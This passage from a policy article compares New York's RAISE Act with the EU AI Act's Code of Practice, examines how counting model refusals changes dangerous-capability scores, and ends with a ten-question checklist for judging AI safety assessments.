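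New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Like California's law, the agreed version requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Faster reporting is useful in an emergency, but the assistant's 10,000 extra hospital stays would not count as a safety incident under either law, because no single event causes them.

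The EU's AI Act goes further, but unevenly. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a dispute during the drafting of the Code over whether to focus on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as harm to fundamental rights. In the resulting compromise, the Code's five broad types of risk include fundamental rights, but the four risks that providers must always assess cover those rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation.

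A provider therefore has to address a diffuse harm only if it identifies the harm as systemic in its own search. That is doubtful for the gradual loss of skill and unlikely for the hours lost to invented references. The high-risk rules will cover unfair ranking of job applicants, but they will apply only to each recruitment tool separately.

### Should regulators set the criteria?

Martino Lena's main criticism is that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms providers still partly define for themselves. The Code lists when providers must disclose something, but leaves them a lot of freedom to decide what is relevant and what justification is good enough.

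One of her examples is that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested the capabilities of its Astra model. When a model refuses a dangerous task, the tester can't tell whether the model was able to do it, so counting refusals as successes avoids underestimating the model. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50. Its score is 80% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 60% if the tester leaves them out. If a company has a tier that starts at 50%, this seemingly technical choice could determine whether the model reaches it.

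Martino Lena thinks fixed standards set by regulators, the obvious remedy, may be the wrong target because the technology moves so fast. Models improved so quickly on the Cybench hacking puzzles that a pass mark set in 2024 would have been out of date by the end of 2025, which supports her view. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps where companies have to make judgements of this kind. Companies would record what they chose and why, and the AI Office could compare their answers and challenge the outliers.

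This would make assessments much easier to compare, but a company could openly record a poor choice and keep it. Regulators could go further without setting a pass mark, for example by requiring everyone to report results with refusals counted both ways.

The argument about speed is also much weaker for diffuse harms. A test of hacking ability goes out of date when models improve, but a limit on extra hospital stays or lost writing skill concerns harm to people, so regulators could set it now and keep it for years. Paying for the studies that would show whether companies had met the limit is harder.

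### A checklist for a finished assessment

A reader who has an assessment of a general-purpose AI system can ask:

1. Which versions, tools, filters and products does it cover, and which does it leave out?
2. Does it list harms for which no test exists yet, with a name and a date beside each?
3. Where did each important number come from, and how far off could it be?
4. When a study found no harm, how much harm could it have missed?
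5. Did the company write its limits before it saw the results, and do they cover both total harm and the people at greatest risk?
6. Did anyone attack all the safeguards together, or only one at a time?
7. Who can restrict the product today, and does that person's pay depend on its growth?
8. Who chose the outside evaluators, what did the company refuse to show them, and could they publish their findings?
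9. Which changes would make the assessment invalid, and who is watching for them?
10. Which harms does the company leave to deployers, regulators or rivals, and have any of them agreed to measure those harms?
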